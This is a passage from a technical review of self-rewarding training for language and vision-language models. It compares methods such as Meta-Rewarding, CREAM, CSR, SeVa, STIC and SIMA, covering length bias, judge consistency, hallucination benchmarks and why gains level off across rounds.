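Other results were less favourable. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the win rate. On MT-Bench, the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose by 0.34 points out of 10, compared with 0.55 for the other subjects. Scores fell on seven of nine standard benchmarks over the two rounds, including from 78.14% to 72.35% on the easier ARC questions, from 35.48% to 31.86% on a set of factual questions, and from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, and point out that several of these tests compare the probabilities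 of given options, which the training did not target. That does not explain the fall on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

The experiment also used several outside signals. People wrote the seed answers and ranked the examples that taught grading. Without those grading examples, the model gave almost everything a 4, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts. The researchers picked the rubric after trying several. With another five-point rubric, the same model matched the human order in 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helped decide when to stop training by comparing, every 200 steps, the latest answers to 253 prompts with those from the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

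### Length bias

Yuan and colleagues suggest that self-rewarding could become "a kind of virtuous circle", in which training on graded pairs improves the model's writing, a model that writes better also judges better, and better judging produces better pairs for the next round. The claim that the writing improves is hard to check because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers. If the model has this bias when it grades itself, the preferred answer in each pair is usually the longer one, and training makes the next model more verbose. GPT-4, which judges the final test, then favours the longer answers too.

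AlpacaEval now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this bias. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran self-rewarding for three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round and then fell to 24.01%, so almost all of the apparent gain came from length.

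*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to counter the bias when choosing pairs. Among answers with similarly high scores, the method prefers the shortest, and among those with similarly low scores, it rejects the longest. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how close counts as similar. An answer is in the top group if its score is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

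and in the bottom group if its score is at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. With scores between 3.8 and 4.8 and $\rho=0.4$, the method picks the shortest answer that scores at least 4.4 and rejects the longest that scores at most 4.2.

With this control, four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.47% to 35.49% while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. That model's writing therefore improved, at least as judged by GPT-4. In the fourth round, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 lowered the ordinary win rate from 36.11% to 31.95% but raised the length-controlled rate from 34.68% to 35.83%. Length alone can thus change an ordinary win rate by several points.

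### Does a better writer judge better, and does better judging help?

Yuan and colleagues expected judging to improve because grading an answer is itself a matter of following instructions. Their results offer modest support. Training on the human-ranked grading examples raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three more points. The Llama 3 experiment is a clearer test, because the model's writing improved over four rounds but its judgement of human answers did not. Its agreement with human rankings started at 63.20%, went to 63.04%, 64.14% and 60.23%, and ended at 61.48%. It may have improved at judging its own answers, where its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 61.66% to 54.89% and then rose to 64.44%.

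Better judging usually leads to better training data. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's own grades with those of AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ gave about the same results as self-grading, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) combined an outside reward model with the correct answers to the training questions. After one round, Llama 2's average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.35% to 58.86% with this help, but fell to 48.00% with its own judgements.

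However, a larger or more reputable judge does not always train a better model. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.63% after one round of training with a 34-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 27.85% when it judged its own answers. The researchers suspect that the larger judge favoured long answers.

Even an accurate judge needs answers that differ in quality, and those differences shrink as the model improves, because its worst answers improve along with its best. Yidong Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers from four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. A five-point scale makes this worse, because more and more answers score close to the maximum.

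### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives the model a third role, judging its own gradings. As in self-rewarding, the model writes answers and grades them, producing seven answers per prompt and eleven gradings per answer. For each prompt, the method then selects the answer whose grades vary most. The model compares its gradings of that answer in pairs and decides which one in each pair follows the rubric more accurately. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because it tends to favour gradings in a particular position. The results give each grading an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The best- and worst-rated gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of gradings together.

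Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.44% after four rounds, about four points above self-rewarding with the same length control. The advantage was 2.3 points after the second round and only 0.6 after the third. Most of it appeared in the fourth, which is odd because the model had trained on its gradings only in the first two. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, it scored 29.1% after the final round and self-rewarding scored 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

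Having the model judge its own judgements also introduced a bias toward high scores. In the first round, the model preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time. In the second, it preferred the higher score 97.68% of the time, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The model also increasingly preferred the grading shown first, which the researchers say hindered further improvement in the third round. Agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.64% after the second round and ended at 62.96%, slightly below where it began.

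The method used no new human answers during the four rounds, but it began with Yuan and colleagues' grading examples and used their Llama 2-Chat prompts. The researchers also intervened in the loop by choosing a new checkpoint in every round and changing the length setting in most.

### Consistency as a check

*CREAM* and self-consistent internal rewards, a method from Zhou and colleagues, both compare two judgements from within the system to look for likely misjudgements without an outside judge.

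CREAM compares successive rounds. It doesn't ask for written grades, which Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues found unreliable in models of about seven billion parameters. Instead, it uses the reward implied by DPO, which is higher the more likely an answer has become since the original model. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five answers by this reward. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs for every prompt, $C=0.8$. CREAM then trains on each best–worst pair in both directions, with different weights:

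$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{best},\text{worst})+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{worst},\text{best})$$

Let $P$ be the probability that the first answer beats the second, according to the model being trained. The loss for a pair is $-C\log P-(1-C)\log(1-P)$, which is smallest at $P=C$. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing $P$ towards 1, whereas CREAM stops at 0.8 in this example.

Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues describe this as learning less from pairs where it is unclear which answer is better. But their algorithm uses a single $C$ for the whole round, so it treats clear and doubtful pairs alike. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making every label less certain. After two rounds on Llama 3, plain self-rewarding averaged 80.71% over five benchmarks, compared with 81.29% with a hand-set $C$ and 83.37% with the calculated one.

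Two successive models can also agree on the same mistake. Under plain self-rewarding, they agreed on only 39% of pairs after the first round and 46% after the second, so the original labels were clearly noisy. With CREAM, agreement rose to 73% and 92%, but the model still ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. On the weaker Llama 2, CREAM prevented the collapse to 40.08% seen with plain self-rewarding, but it could not add knowledge the model lacked. Two rounds of CREAM brought the average to 50.51%, about one point above the start, while the outside reward model and correct answers brought it to 59.35%.

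Zhou and colleagues compare two judgements from the same model in the same round. One is the model's written verdict on which of two answers is better, and the other is the reward implied by DPO. In ordinary self-rewarding, these disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as two coin tosses would. Let $P$ be the probability that the implied reward gives to one answer being better, and $Q$ the probability from the written verdict. Training adds the loss

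$$\mathbb{1}[P\text{ confident}]\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+H(Q)\big)+\mathbb{1}[Q\text{ confident}]\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+H(P)\big)$$

where a judgement is confident if it gives one answer a probability above 0.7. Each confident judgement pulls the other towards it. The entropy $H$ is lowest when a judgement is certain, so this term keeps the two from settling on 50–50. At every training step, DPO uses only the pairs on which both judgements currently agree. The method also averages the verdicts from four versions of the judging prompt and subtracts a penalty for length.

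Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%. Training the same starting model with plain self-rewarding gave 10.74%, and using a strong outside reward model gave 15.91%. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the two judgements were right more often when they agreed than either was alone. Leaving out any one component in the third round still raised the win rate from 18.49% to at least 22.43%, so no single component explains the improvement. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, which suggests that the model learned to give answers that GPT-4 prefers without gaining knowledge or mathematical skill.

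### Keeping good and bad answers apart

Yidong Wang and colleagues tackle the shrinking gap between preferred and rejected answers. The DPO gradient for a pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. The first factor is never more than 1. The bracket shrinks as the two answers become more alike inside the network, so the training signal fades.

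The method can take rejected answers from an older model and preferred answers from a newer one. In each round, the current model and the original model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all fourteen. The best answer from the current model becomes the preferred one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If one of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces that answer. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

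Two rounds of this take about as much computation as four rounds of self-rewarding. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 19.92% for self-rewarding. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 70B, at 38.70% compared with 35.57%. Most of the gain on the 8B model came from the old rejected answers, which gave 25.73% when used alone for four rounds. Old rejected answers had worked less well in SPIN, whose preferred answers never improve.

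The theory explains why gains might shrink, but Yidong Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that self-rewarding collapses as a result. In their own experiment, the length-controlled win rate still rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round, after the quality gap had become much smaller.

### How long the gains lasted

The table gives results after each round. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and "reasoning" is the average over the five benchmarks in the CREAM experiment. All figures are percentages.

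| Method | Model | Measure | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B | win rate | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | | | |
| Self-rewarding with length control | Llama 3 8B | LC | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 | |
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama 3 8B | LC | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 | |
| Self-rewarding | Llama 3 | reasoning | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
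| CREAM | Llama 3 | reasoning | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Self-rewarding | Mistral-7B-Instruct | LC | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 | | |
| Self-consistent internal rewards | Mistral-7B-Instruct | LC | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 | | |
| Self-consistent internal rewards | Mistral-7B | LC | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | | |
| Self-rewarding | Llama 3.1 8B | LC | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | |
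| Old rejected answers only | Llama 3.1 8B | LC | 8.73 | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 | |
| Old rejected and future preferred answers | Llama 3.1 8B | LC | 8.73 | 20.48 | 27.94 | | | |

In the longest runs, which lasted five rounds, plain self-rewarding gained less than a point and then lost more in each round than in the one before, while CREAM peaked in the third round and then declined slowly. Self-consistent internal rewards gained only 0.19 points in its third round on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but on the weaker Mistral-7B its largest gain came in that round. Meta-Rewarding's gains showed no clear trend. The runs of these last two methods were too short to show when the gains would stop, as were the two rounds with future answers. The starting model and the method used to repair self-rewarding both affect how soon the gains run out.

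### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Self-rewarding helped least with mathematics, where a single score has to sum up a long chain of reasoning. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones. The two agreed at a rate of 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose between two possible next steps.

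The model therefore judges individual steps. At each point in a solution, it writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair of them. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the one with the most. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of steps rather than on whole answers.

Over three rounds, judging steps raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Judging whole answers raised the smaller model's average from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger model's from 57.1% to 55.8%. That decline came entirely from two tests with only 30 and 40 problems. On the other four tests, judging whole answers left the larger model's average almost unchanged, while judging steps raised it by 1.3 points.

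Zhang and colleagues say that the improvement came without additional guidance after the initial training, but the initial training was substantial. It used nearly 29,000 worked solutions, which OpenAI's o1 model had divided into steps. A separate model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, selected the judging examples, and o1 wrote the explanations for them. This training raised the smaller model's accuracy at judging steps from 57.2% to 92.8%. Three rounds of self-training then made both models better at mathematics but barely changed their judging. The smaller model's accuracy was 92.2% afterwards, and the larger model's remained at 95.6%.

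## Reducing hallucination in vision-language models with self-made preference pairs (2024 to 2025)

A model can judge a step in a calculation from the text alone, but judging a description of a photograph also requires using the photograph. Vision-language models often rely too little on the image, and a model that hallucinates an object for this reason may also rate its own description highly.

### Why language habits can override the picture

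Most experiments in this area train LLaVA, an open vision-language model with three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projection network converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer from the converted picture and the question. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions.

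Datasets of instructions about images are much smaller than text-only ones, so patterns the language model learned from text strongly influence its answers about images. In an example from *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA describes a cat on a garden bench and adds two chairs that aren't in the picture, one close to the bench and another further away. A text about such a garden might well mention chairs.

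Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, call this problem modality misalignment. They note that it can occur even when the language model is factually reliable and the encoder represents the image well. A simple identity shows how. The log-probability of a description $y$, given a prompt $x$ and an image $I$, splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,I)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,I)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

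$\log\pi(y\mid x)$ measures how likely the description would be without the picture, and the ratio measures how much the picture changes that likelihood. If the ratio stays close to 1, the model's confidence in a description mostly reflects how common such descriptions are. Text-only self-rewarding, applied unchanged to such a model, may therefore reward the same details the model tends to invent.

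### What CHAIR and POPE measure

CHAIR tests captions of photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. A program compares the objects named in each caption with the labels and computes two percentages:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

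Suppose one caption names a dog, a ball and a fence that isn't there, and another correctly names a cat. $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is then 50% and $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 25%. Neither metric counts omissions or wrong colours, positions or actions. A model can therefore lower its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ by mentioning fewer objects. If each mention has the same independent chance $h$ of being hallucinated, a caption with $n$ mentions contains at least one hallucination with probability $1-(1-h)^n$, which falls as $n$ falls.

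POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Half of the objects are present, so a model that always answers no gets half of the questions right. The absent objects are either random, common in general, or often found alongside what the picture shows. The last group is the hardest for a model that relies on language patterns instead of the picture.

### Worse answers from distorted images

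The simplest way to make a preference pair is to distort the image. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues introduced SeVa, in which the model answers the same question about an image and a distorted copy. The answer to the original is preferred and the answer to the copy is rejected. SeVa drops pairs with identical answers and trains the model on the rest with one pass of DPO, without checking whether either answer is correct.

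The preferred response is only what the model would normally have written, so it's not obvious why training should improve on it. The analysis of an ideal round of SPIN gives a reason. With a distorted image $I'$ as the source of rejected answers, the same derivation gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x,I)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,I)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,I')}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

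An answer gains probability if the model was more likely to give it for the clear image than for the distorted one. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often for a clear image, but gives the first 25% of the time and the second 75% of the time for a noisy version. With $\beta=1$, the ideal update raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 75%, even if that answer misreads the image.

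Zhu and colleagues took 16,000 image–question pairs from LLaVA's own training data, mostly about text in photographs and on book covers, and ignored the reference answers. About half of the pairs remained after filtering. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades, rose from 30.5 to 37.2. Medium distortion worked best. Moderate noise produced the 37.2, while flipping the image raised the score to only 33.7 and heavy noise to 34.6. They conclude that the most useful rejected answers are wrong but hard to tell from good ones.

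The evidence on hallucination is weaker. SeVa raised the POPE score from 85.9 to 86.7. Scores on random objects stayed about the same (89.5 and 89.4), while scores on harder questions, about objects that often accompany those in the picture, rose from 81.7 to 83.6. A model with weaker language habits should improve on these harder questions. But ordinary fine-tuning on about 102,000 examples from the same sources, with reference answers, also reached 86.7. SeVa needed far less data and no reference answers.

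SeVa also made answers longer on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions about 24 images and also uses GPT-4 as the grader. Longer answers can contain new mistakes. As an example of improved knowledge, Zhu and colleagues show the trained 13B model identifying a still from *Casablanca* and naming Sidney Greenstreet as the actor who plays Victor Laszlo, but Paul Henreid played that role. The original model described two men in suits having a conversation, which is less informative but avoids the error.

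*LLaVA Critic* (Xiong, 2025) describes BPO, a method that uses similar pairs. It either generates the rejected answers from distorted images or has a text-only language model insert errors.

### Worse answers from bad prompts

STIC, which Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, also tries to improve the preferred answer. The model describes the image by following a careful step-by-step prompt, and this description becomes the preferred response. To get the rejected response, the program randomly either gives the model an image with low resolution or altered colours, or uses a "bad" prompt that asks for objects that would logically belong in the scene. The bad prompt is meant to make the model follow its language habits.

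When the colours were altered in a photograph of a skier in a blue and yellow jacket, the model described a purple jacket and a purple sky. That description may be accurate for the altered picture, but it is wrong for the original, which is the picture it is paired with in training. Lowering the resolution is a less reliable way to produce a wrong answer. In a low-resolution example, the model still described the blue and yellow clothing correctly, so the "worse" answer was not clearly wrong.

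Deng and colleagues made preference pairs from 6,000 unlabelled COCO images. They trained the model on them using DPO with an added loss term, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x,I)$, that directly raises the probability of the preferred description. A second stage reused 5,000 examples from the model's earlier fine-tuning, with the model's own description of the image placed before each question and the original reference answer kept as the target. At test time, the model could also describe the image before answering.

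LLaVA-1.6-7B's average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7. Without training, describing the image first lowered the original model's average to 52.5. Training on the rejected descriptions also helped. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned only on the preferred ones in the first stage, the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 77.3 to 76.7, while the full method raised it to 79.2. The seven benchmarks cover science questions, charts, text in images and general conversation, but don't include the hallucination benchmarks CHAIR and POPE. The gains therefore show better question answering but don't directly show fewer hallucinations.

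The model wrote both descriptions, but people and GPT-4 decided which should be better. GPT-4 drafted the prompts, and the researchers selected the good ones and tested them on COCO images. The second stage also needed reference answers.

### A critic with the answer in front of it

Wang and colleagues instead have the model choose between two of its ordinary answers. In their method, SIMA, the model answers each question twice, once by always taking the most likely next token and once by random sampling. It then compares the two answers using the reference answer from LLaVA's training data, two worked examples of judging, and three criteria: whether the answer gets the objects, their relationships and their attributes right. DPO then trains the model on its choices.

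The reference answer is a strong outside signal. It lets the model compare two texts, which it can do well without making much use of the image. Wang and colleagues write that SIMA needs no external models or data, and argue that using the references is reasonable because LLaVA had already trained on them. The references still bring in outside information, and GPT-4 had helped create LLaVA's instruction data.

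The model's choices matched the researchers' on 78.2% of 500 pairs without the three criteria and 89.8% with them. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, matched on 95.6%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 50.8% to 40.9%, and $\text{CHAIR}_I$ from 11.7% to 10.4%.

If reference answers are available, a model can be trained to prefer them to its own answers, as in SPIN. Wang and colleagues tried this, and $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell only to 47.3%. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest a possible reason in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Descriptions by a stronger model may include details that a weaker model can't make out, so training on them teaches the weaker model to guess. SIMA uses the reference only to help choose between answers that the model could write itself.

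### How Calibrated Self-Rewarding works

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) scores descriptions one sentence at a time, without reference answers. Zhou and colleagues began with about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's training data. For each image and prompt, the model writes several candidate first sentences. The program scores them, keeps some of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and has the model continue from each. This repeats until the descriptions are complete. Keeping low-scoring sentences ensures that the search also produces poor descriptions, which can serve as rejected responses.

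The score for a sentence $s$ combines two measures. One, $R_T(s)$, is the probability that the model gives to the sentence after the prompt, the image and the text so far. The other comes from CLIP, which converts the image and the sentence into vectors. CSR measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is larger when CLIP finds that they match:

$$R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(F_I(I),F_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

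The combined reward is

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s),\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

A description's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards. As in text-only self-rewarding, the descriptions with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair for DPO. In the next round, the resulting model writes new descriptions of the same images and serves as DPO's reference model. The main experiments ran for three rounds.

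Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model, giving the image score some weight improves answers as long as the weight isn't too large. The proof assumes that the correct answer depends mostly on the image while the current model depends mostly on the text. The theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds.

### How much of the reward is the model's own

With the formula as printed, the CLIP score would determine nearly every choice. A cosine of 0.30 contributes $0.9\times 30=27$ points, while the model's own probability can contribute at most 0.1. A difference of just over 0.001 in the cosine would outweigh that maximum. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.012 and would add 0.0012 points.

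The experiments probably used a different scale from the printed formula. The appendix reports average first-round rewards of 0.49 for preferred descriptions and 0.46 for rejected ones, far too low for that formula with ordinary CLIP scores. After three rounds, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ was 40.8% with $\lambda=0.1$, 28.2% with 0.5 and 21.0% with 0.9. These results should have been similar on the printed scale, where CLIP would usually dominate even at 0.1. With only one of the two measures, the 7B model's average over all benchmarks reached at most 67.66, compared with 70.99 with both. Both sets of results suggest that the model's own probability must have had some influence, but Zhou and colleagues do not give the rescaled formula, so the size of that influence is unknown.

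CLIP's scores are a partly external signal, since LLaVA already contains a CLIP image encoder but not CLIP's text encoder or the comparison between the two. LLaVA writes every sentence, and CLIP's scores mostly determine which ones it is trained to prefer. The results for $\lambda$ suggest why this is useful, since hallucination fell least when the model's own probability had the most weight.

### Results over five rounds

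On LLaVA-1.5-7B, three rounds of CSR reduced $\text{CHAIR}_S$ from 48.8% to 21.0%. Plain self-rewarding, with judging prompts based on Yuan and colleagues' text-only method, reduced it to 24.0%, so most of the reduction didn't require CLIP. The difference was larger on LLaVA-Bench, where plain self-rewarding lowered the score from 63.4 to 61.2 and CSR raised it to 71.1. CLIP's contribution was clearer on the 13B model, where $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 48.3% to 37.0% with plain self-rewarding and to 28.0% with CSR. The 13B model's LLaVA-Bench score fell from 70.7 to 65.6 with plain self-rewarding and rose to 74.7 with CSR.

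These figures can't be compared directly with SIMA's. POVID, an earlier method that uses GPT-4 to insert errors into reference answers, has a $\text{CHAIR}_S$ of 35.2% in Zhou and colleagues' results and 48.4% in Wang and colleagues'. The two groups used different samples of images, and different prompts may also have affected the results.

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.62% for the 7B model, a relative increase from 65.96 to 70.99 on a 100-point scale, or about five points. For the 13B model, the average rose from 67.56 to 71.10, which they report as 5.25%. They calculate these averages by dividing the two scores from MME, a test of perception and reasoning, by 16 and 4, and subtracting the CHAIR percentages from 100. The same calculation on the twelve published scores for the 7B model gives slightly different averages, 66.6 before training and 72.1 after it. The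 two CHAIR scores, which come from the same 500 captions, account for 56% of that rise. Without them, the average of the other ten scores rises by 2.9 points.

The appendix continues both runs to a fifth round. The averages in this table follow the same rule.

| Model | Round | Average | LLaVA-Bench | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ | POPE | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | start | 66.6 | 63.4 | 48.8 | 14.9 | 85.90 | 89.0 |
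| 7B | 1 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 86.94 | 80.6 |
| 7B | 2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 86.82 | 82.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 87.01 | 83.3 |
| 7B | 4 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 87.05 | 81.3 |
| 7B | 5 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 87.16 | 82.1 |
| 13B | start | 68.1 | 70.7 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 85.90 | 89.7 |
| 13B | 1 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 87.28 | 98.9 |
| 13B | 2 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 7.8 | 87.33 | 105.0 |
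| 13B | 3 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 87.30 | 107.8 |
| 13B | 4 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 27.4 | 7.4 | 87.20 | 112.3 |
| 13B | 5 | 71.7 | 74.0 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 87.18 | 102.4 |

About three quarters of the 7B model's gain came in the first round. The next four rounds added roughly 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 points. The 13B model peaked in the third round and then got slightly worse. With 500 captions, a $\text{CHAIR}_S$ near 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the changes after the third round may be due to chance.

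CSR reused the same images and prompts every round, which could explain some of the levelling off. But SIMA drew a new sample of 17,000 prompts for each round, and its average score on the 13B model also stopped rising in the third round.

The gap between the average rewards of preferred and rejected descriptions fell from 0.033 to 0.025 after the first round of CSR, then stayed at about 0.026. Zhou and colleagues think closer pairs improve learning because they are harder to tell apart. Other researchers, working on text-only self-rewarding, blamed a shrinking gap for weaker training. Neither explanation fits these figures well, because the gains kept shrinking after the gap levelled off.

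### Could shorter or more cautious captions explain the gains?

Shorter captions explain little of CSR's result. The 7B model's captions became about 6% shorter over three rounds. If the number of objects mentioned fell in proportion and the share of invented objects stayed the same, the formula for $n$ mentions predicts that $\text{CHAIR}_S$ would fall from 48.8% to about 47%, but it fell to 21.0%. To reach 21.0% through shortening alone, the average caption would have to mention about one and a half objects instead of four. The 13B model's captions became 20% longer, yet $\text{CHAIR}_S$ still fell by 20 points. The added length may be a side effect of the reward, which, as printed, is a sum over sentences and so favours descriptions with more sentences.

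It is harder to rule out that the model has become more cautious, because a caption can stay long while naming fewer objects. Zhou and colleagues compare descriptions of a photograph of a blue and white bus. The original LLaVA mentions a building, several cars, three people and a traffic light. After CSR, the model mentions the bus and one car, reads the destination "Artesia" from the sign, and uses the rest of the caption to say that pedestrians and other vehicles would easily notice the bus. Such remarks lengthen a caption with almost no risk of worsening its CHAIR score. The published tables give caption length but not the share of real objects that the captions mention, which would settle the question.

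POPE provides a partial check because its questions determine which objects the model must address. The 7B model's accuracy rose by only 1.1 points in three rounds, while its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell by more than half. Its F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms, rose from 84.29 to 85.93. If half of the questions have the answer yes, these figures imply that the model recognised about 79% of the objects that were present, up from 76%, and wrongly answered yes for about 5% of absent objects, up from 4%. The gain on POPE therefore came from recognising more of the objects present, not from greater caution or better rejection of absent objects. Much of the large CHAIR improvement may come from a change in which objects the model mentions.

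A model may also mention an object in a free description even though, when asked directly, it can say that the object isn't in the image. Chen and colleagues propose using this kind of gap between generating and discriminating for self-supervision.

### Better starting models and outside judges

Deng and colleagues found that STIC improved the newer LLaVA-1.6 by an average of 4.0 points and LLaVA-1.5 by 1.7, and suggest that more capable models may improve more. Results across model sizes don't consistently support this. On MM-Vet, the 7B model gained more than the 13B model with SeVa (6.7 and 5.6 points), STIC (2.8 and 1.6) and CSR (3.4 and 2.4). With SIMA, the 13B model gained more (2.2 points, compared with 1.1), but its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the 7B model. Wang and colleagues trained the 13B SIMA model for one pass over the data instead of three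 because it overfitted easily.

CSR also had less effect on hallucination in Vila, another 7B model, which already invented fewer objects and so had less to gain. Its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 31.0% to 28.0% over three rounds. $\text{CHAIR}_I$ fell from 8.8% to 7.9% in the first round, then rose to 8.2%. Vila's average over all the benchmarks rose by 3.37%, less than half the relative gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

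*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with CSR, moves further from self-judging. It argues that a judge with the same weights as the model being trained amplifies that model's biases. The model still generates the answers, but a separate judge ranks them. For images, the judge can use programs that detect objects, outline them and write short captions. A reward model then checks each preference pair, and if the quality is too low, the system rewrites the prompts for both the model and the judge and tries again. *Anyprefer* reports an average improvement of 3.66% on nine vision-language datasets, still starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 30.05% on three medical image datasets.

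## Why early gains ran out: checking ability, variety and model collapse

In many of the text and image experiments so far, most of the gain came in the early rounds. For SPIN, this is because the set of preferred answers is fixed. A model that judges its own answers has no fixed target, so its progress depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones and on whether it still writes both.

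### How much a model gains by checking itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability separately from the effects of training. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, which for mathematics is its accuracy. A checker $g$ gives each answer a score $s_g$, and a weight $w$ turns the scores into a new distribution:

$$f_g(y\mid x)\ \propto\ f(y\mid x)\;w\big(s_g(x,y)\big)$$

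In the simplest version, $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the checker just discards low-scoring answers. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

When a model checks its own answers, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. The gap is then how much its answers would improve if training made them exactly as good as the ones it keeps.

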